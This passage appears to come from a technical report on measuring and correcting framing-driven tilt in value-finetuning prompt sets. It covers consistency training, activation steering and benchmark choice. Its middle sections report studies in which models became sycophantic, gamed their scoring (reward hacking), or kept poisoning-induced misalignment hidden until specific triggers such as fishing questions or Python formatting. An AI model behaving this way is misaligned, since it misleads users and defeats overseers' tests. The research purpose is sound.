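| Mean lean | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Sensitivity | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A test that reported only the mean, or that used only neutral questions, would find no difference between them. But Model A supports equity whoever is asking, while Model B largely gives users the view they came with. For models as symmetrical as these, the score on any other mix of prompts is

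**score = mean lean + sensitivity × (favourable share − hostile share)**

The test's mix of framings determines which model appears to value equity more. If half the test prompts are favourable and a tenth are hostile, as in the filtered training set, Model A scores 0.42 and Model B scores 0.60, so Model B appears to value equity more. If half are hostile and a tenth are favourable, the ranking reverses, with Model A scoring 0.38 and Model B 0.20.

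High sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, since a user who asks for a speech against the discount should get one. Chalkidis found that writing requests moved answers much further than requests for information or opinions did, so the developer should report sensitivity separately for each type of request. For speeches and essays, asking whether both sides get equally good help, as Anthropic does, is more useful than measuring sensitivity.

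The average can also hide sensitivity when framing has opposite effects on different questions. Suppose the favourable version scores 0.3 higher than the hostile one on half the questions and 0.3 lower on the other half. The overall sensitivity is then zero, even though the wording changes every answer. To catch this, the developer can also report the average size of the gap across questions, regardless of direction. Random variation between answers makes this figure larger than zero even for a model unaffected by framing, so it needs to be compared with a baseline, the average gap between two batches of answers to the same wording. If that baseline is 0.25, a gap of 0.3 between framings is mostly noise.

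## Correcting a tilted prompt set

A developer who finds a tilt can change how the prompts are worded, who writes them, which examples stay in the set, or which responses go with them. Retraining experiments support some of these repairs, but for others the evidence shows only how a model's answers change with the prompt.

### Changing the wording

Counterbalancing equalizes the shares of prompts with each slant, but the responses still tilt overall if one slant shifts them more than the other, as happened on immigration. Chalkidis found a larger gap on the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.4 mini's answers to information-seeking prompts with a pro-Ukrainian slant leaned 1.15 points toward Ukraine on the scale from −2 to +2. Its answers to those with a pro-Russian slant still leaned 0.10 toward Ukraine, close to the 0.06 for neutral prompts. An equal mix of the two slants would average 0.63, about ten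 times the neutral lean. On AI adoption, the answers shifted toward the user's view whichever side the user took, so an equal mix would average closer to neutral, at 0.22 toward enthusiasm.

A counterbalanced set can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by rewarding balance and helpfulness together. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on about 1,000 political prompts. For half of these, a judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. The reward also depended on a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer earned little. For the other half, the reward depended on helpfulness alone.

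The researchers then gave the model matched requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. Its score for treating both sides with similar rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The helpfulness score averages individual answers instead of comparing the two in each pair, so some of its rise may be because the model became more helpful to everyone. On Anthropic's paired-request evaluation, which does compare the two sides, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

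Neutral rewriting removes the slant from each prompt. Chalkidis's neutral model-written prompts drew nearly neutral answers, so a well-instructed generator can write neutral prompts. But wording that seems fair can still sway the answer. Chalkidis's templates for users who favour AI called the policy response to it "adequate". Requests for information built on these templates drew answers that leaned only 0.28 toward enthusiasm, compared with 1.00 for model-written prompts on the same side. Chalkidis suggests that raising the question of adequacy at all comes across as doubt. Rewriting "How do we fix unfair rural prices?" as "Are rural prices fair?" could introduce doubt in the same way.

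Changing a few words in a prompt is safer than rewriting it. Some of Chalkidis's generated prompts referred to an unnamed war, and the repair changed only the vague words, such as replacing "both peoples" with "both Israelis and Palestinians". Rewriting can also weaken what the model learns, as it did when Nie and colleagues made statements about values more static. A set with no slanted prompts gives the model no practice with the slanted questions users will ask.

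An item-specific question asks "How should rural prices compare with city prices?" instead of "Do you agree that rural customers should pay less?" Survey research and tests of models' yes-no biases support this rewording, but nobody appears to have tested it in values finetuning. It also doesn't remove presuppositions, since "How much less should rural customers pay?" is item-specific but still leading. A set of only item-specific questions would read like a questionnaire, and few users write that way.

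### Changing who writes the prompts

Using several prompt generators should dilute the habits of each one. Chalkidis proposes this but hasn't tested it. Mixing generators can't remove habits they share, and models from different companies often lean the same way politically. The developer should therefore audit each generator separately and look for ones whose slants differ. The responses should still come from one model, because a trained model can pick up the traits of whichever model wrote its responses.

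Another option is to show the generator real users' prompts as examples. Chalkidis did this, and people ranked the resulting prompts almost as realistic as real ones overall. The gap was wider for requests for opinions, where real prompts ranked first 41.7% of the time and model-written ones 31.7%. The generator also received detailed instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

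Real prompts are also scarce and lopsided. The chat logs contained nine writing requests about immigration, and only four prompts of any kind about the recent conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began after most of the logs were collected. Most of the immigration prompts that took a side favored restricting immigration. A developer who draws examples at random passes this skew to the generator. Drawing equal numbers from each side avoids this, if the logs contain enough of both.

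### Removing overused patterns

In Google DeepMind's retraining test, deleting examples based on how they opened reduced the share of responses that gave a direct verdict on the user's premise from 52% to 41%, and the share that offered emotional validation from 26% to 20%. The delusion score barely changed. Both filtered models still scored much better on delusion than a model trained without generated data.

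Each deletion removed only about a fifth of the habit it targeted. The rest may have come from pretraining, from the ordinary chat data in the training mix, or from examples that the filter missed. The delusion score is stronger evidence against repairing a dataset by its surface features. Removing openings that validated the user's feelings left the model's acceptance of delusions much as it was, even though such validation had seemed a plausible first step toward accepting them. The content after the opening apparently mattered more.

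Deletion should work better when the pattern is itself the unwanted behaviour, as it was when Gemini learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?" In the pricing set, deleting every prompt that contains "gouging" might make the trained model use the word less while still siding with customers. It would also remove some of the angriest customers from the data, whereas rewriting those prompts would keep them. For its training documents, the DeepMind team added overused patterns to the list of things the generator and rewriter should avoid.

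### Mixing in ordinary data

Mixing generated examples with ordinary training data mainly protects a model's other abilities. Google DeepMind's team found that finetuning on generated data alone after ordinary training worked less well and was more likely to cause strange behaviour. Without ordinary data, the model sometimes became worse at using tools, because none of the generated examples included tool use.

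Mixing other data into a tilted prompt set can hide the tilt without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisoned recipes were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

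Another experiment mixed 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat. The trained models looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions, but when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Training on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 harmless examples also left misalignment that code-related prompts could bring out.

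Poisonous recipes are far worse than slanted questions about internet prices, so these rates don't apply here, but the same arithmetic does. Adding 15,000 unrelated examples to 5,000 pricing examples divides the average tilt by four without changing any of the pricing examples. The developer should therefore test the model on questions like those in the original prompt set as well as on general ones.

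### Training a model to answer alike across framings

Consistency training leaves the slant in the prompt and changes the response paired with it. In the simplest version, the model answers a clean prompt, and the developer trains it to give the same answer when a leading cue is added. For example, the model answers the plain question about rural prices, then learns to give that answer when the question comes with the finance team's warning. The responses then lean equally under every framing, so the data tilt is zero whatever the mix of prompts.

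*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and went from 86.0% to 89.2%. A second version, which trains the model's activations on the slanted prompt to match those on the clean one, reached 80.1% with Gemma and 86.7% with Gemini.

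The answers have to come from the model being trained. When the researchers instead used old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini avoided the suggested answer only 81.4% of the time, and its accuracy on the same test without suggestions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

A later method, from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), trains the model to be consistent using its own answers to the slanted prompt. A frozen copy of the model, given the clean prompt, computes the probability of each word or part of a word in those answers, and training makes the improbable ones rarer. Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with this method and to 11.2% with training on fixed answers. Training on fixed answers also lowered one model's score on a maths test by 28 points, a loss that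 the new method largely avoided.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced two new methods that match other parts of the model's internal computation, including how it distributes attention over the prompt. Both reduced sycophancy more than training on outputs did. But all the methods that matched internal states worsened a Gemma model's tendency to write increasingly distressed answers after repeated rejection, so a developer who fixes one reaction to framing should check the others.

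The main danger is that the clean answer may already be bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) started with models that had been deliberately made sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. Training on activations raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. Training on outputs raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, a split compatible with chance. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring, by about 50 points.

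Africa and Mani suggest that consistency removes behaviour that varies with the prompt and reinforces behaviour that is stable. They also tested methods in which a model scores, filters or revises its own answers. These methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions, so ordinary post-training seems to give some protection against this effect.

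Consistency training can make a model's answers more consistent without correcting the values they express. Suppose a model leans +0.9 toward equity on favourable prompts, +0.4 on neutral ones and −0.1 on hostile ones. Successful training would bring all three to +0.4. If the developer intended a weaker lean toward equity, the model will then lean too far however the prompt is framed.

The sycophancy tests also used questions with correct answers, where the user's suggestion is irrelevant. In the pricing case, however, the finance team's warning might contain information that should change the advice. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much. The method is safest when independent readers agree that both prompts in a pair ask the same question.

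### Acting on internal representations

In *Framing Matters*, published in May 2026, Hwang, Kim and colleagues propose a method for making a model's decisions more stable without further training. They first built a test of 24,070 two-option scenarios covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal cases and conflicts between social roles. They then reworded the scenarios to highlight different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or describe an option more vividly, and counted how often the model's choice flipped.

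Their method, VALIGN, makes three changes when the model reads a prompt:

1. A system prompt tells the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to decide by its core values.
2. The method adds a direction to the model's activations. This direction comes from the activations produced when the researchers ask the model which values it bases decisions on.
3. The method removes the part of the activations that lies along four directions associated with changes in time horizon and vividness.

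For one direction v of length 1, the third step replaces the activations h with

**h − (h · v)v**

If h is (0.6, 0.5) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 0.5). This stops the framing from affecting the decision through that direction, but it also blocks anything else that uses the direction.

| Model | Flips before | Flips with VALIGN | Flips when told to be objective |
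|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 53.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made them flip about as often as if they were choosing at random between two options. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also increased flips. A developer can't assume that an instruction to ignore framing will help the response writer.

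Some of the original flips had little to do with framing. Llama changed its choice in 39.9% of cases when the rewording highlighted different values, but in 18.0% when the researchers only paraphrased the scenario. More vivid wording caused no more flips than paraphrasing did (17.4% and 18.5%). VALIGN may therefore help partly by making the model's choices more stable in general.

A developer could use VALIGN on the model that writes the training responses, so that the prompt's slant affects the responses less. Nobody appears to have tried this. VALIGN requires access to the model's activations, and most of its tests offered only two options. It also steers decisions toward values the model already has, so, as with consistency training, fewer flips don't show that the resulting decisions are good.

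### Choosing a benchmark

Matching training prompts to real use is appealing because users ask leading questions. By Chalkidis's published counts, users took a side in 395 of 1,313 real prompts on six political topics (30%). A model trained only on neutral prompts would be unprepared for many such conversations.

A model should not favour a view just because people express it often. Among the real prompts, 83 were sceptical of AI adoption and 23 were enthusiastic, while 40 favoured urgent action on climate change and 24 opposed it. These numbers partly reflect who used a few chat services when researchers collected the logs. A developer who copied these proportions would let those users decide which side appears most often in the training prompts.

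Using equal numbers of opposed prompts avoids that problem, and outsiders can easily check the counts. However, someone still has to decide what the two sides are. Chalkidis criticises IssueBench for including the position "climate change is good", which almost nobody holds. Balancing that position against its opposite would give it half of the slanted prompts.

Equal numbers of prompts slanted each way also aren't neutral when the evidence strongly favors one side. Suppose the company's records show that high prices drove hundreds of rural families offline. Accurate responses will agree with users who assume this and correct users who deny it. With equal numbers of each, the model learns to contradict one side in half of its slanted examples and may become warier of that side in general.

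Supporters of balance can answer that only the questions need to be balanced, and the responses can still follow the evidence. This is a good answer as long as training doesn't also reward responses for landing in the middle. Phan and colleagues do reward the midpoint between two sample answers. They acknowledge that the midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus, and that if the samples are slanted, the model learns to treat that slant as balanced.

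A developer that chooses its target openly states what mix of framings it wants and why, though the target may still be unfair. For policy preferences, Phan and colleagues suggest following a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people deliberate and make recommendations. They also mention simulating an assembly with language models, but simulated citizens can have slants of their own. Simulated voters, for example, moved left when models invented more details about them. An assembly's views on policy also wouldn't determine how many training prompts should lean each way.

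Even so, the strongest case is for an open target, because copying users and splitting prompts equally are also choices, and publishing the choice lets other people recalculate the tilt against a benchmark they prefer. A reasonable default is to match the total share of slanted prompts in real use, divide that share equally between the two sides, and explain any departure. The developer can also report the tilt relative to real users' mix.

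### Repairing one set in numbers

Suppose a set of 5,000 pricing prompts contains 2,500 that favour equity, 2,000 neutral ones and 500 hostile ones. A matched-framing test finds that the responses lean +0.6, +0.1 and −0.2 respectively. The developer follows the default above, with 30% of prompts slanted, so the benchmark is 15% favourable, 70% neutral and 15% hostile. The data tilt is

**(0.50 − 0.15) × 0.6 + (0.40 − 0.70) × 0.1 + (0.10 − 0.15) × (−0.2) = +0.19**

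The table compares several repairs, assuming that the leans stay the same unless the repair replaces the responses.

| Repair | Favourable / neutral / hostile (%) | Data tilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 40 / 10 | +0.19 |
| Slant every prompt, half each way | 50 / 0 / 50 | +0.07 |
| Delete 2,000 favourable prompts | 17 / 67 / 17 | +0.003 |
| Rewrite prompts to match the benchmark | 15 / 70 / 15 | 0 |
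| Rewrite them, then filter as usual | 18 / 73 / 10 | +0.03 |
| Keep the prompts, use neutral-prompt responses throughout | 50 / 40 / 10 | 0 |

Slanting every prompt leaves a tilt because favourable wording moves the responses further than hostile wording does. Deleting prompts almost removes the tilt but discards two fifths of the set, along with many situations the remaining prompts may not cover.

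To match the benchmark, the developer rewrites 1,500 of the favourable prompts as neutral and 250 as hostile. This gives 750 favourable, 3,500 neutral and 750 hostile prompts. The response writer then writes new responses to the rewritten prompts.

The filter can undo some of this work. If it keeps 675 of 750 favourable examples (90%), 2,800 of 3,500 neutral ones (80%) and 375 of 750 hostile ones (50%), the tilt returns to +0.03. The developer can prevent this by setting a quota for each framing and generating replacements until every quota is full. At a 50% pass rate, ending with 750 hostile examples takes 1,500 drafts. The developer may also want to check that the filter isn't keeping only the mildest hostile examples.

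The repaired set is still tilted when measured against other benchmarks. If 25% of real users' prompts favour equity, 70% are neutral and 5% are hostile, the repaired set has a tilt of −0.08 relative to real use. The developer should publish that figure alongside the zero tilt measured on the original benchmark.

The zero holds only if the coder labelled the rewritten prompts correctly, and it doesn't show whether the new wording changed the question or how much the model learns from it. The developer therefore needs to have people label a sample of the new prompts, repeat the matched-framing test, and train copies of the model on the original and repaired sets.
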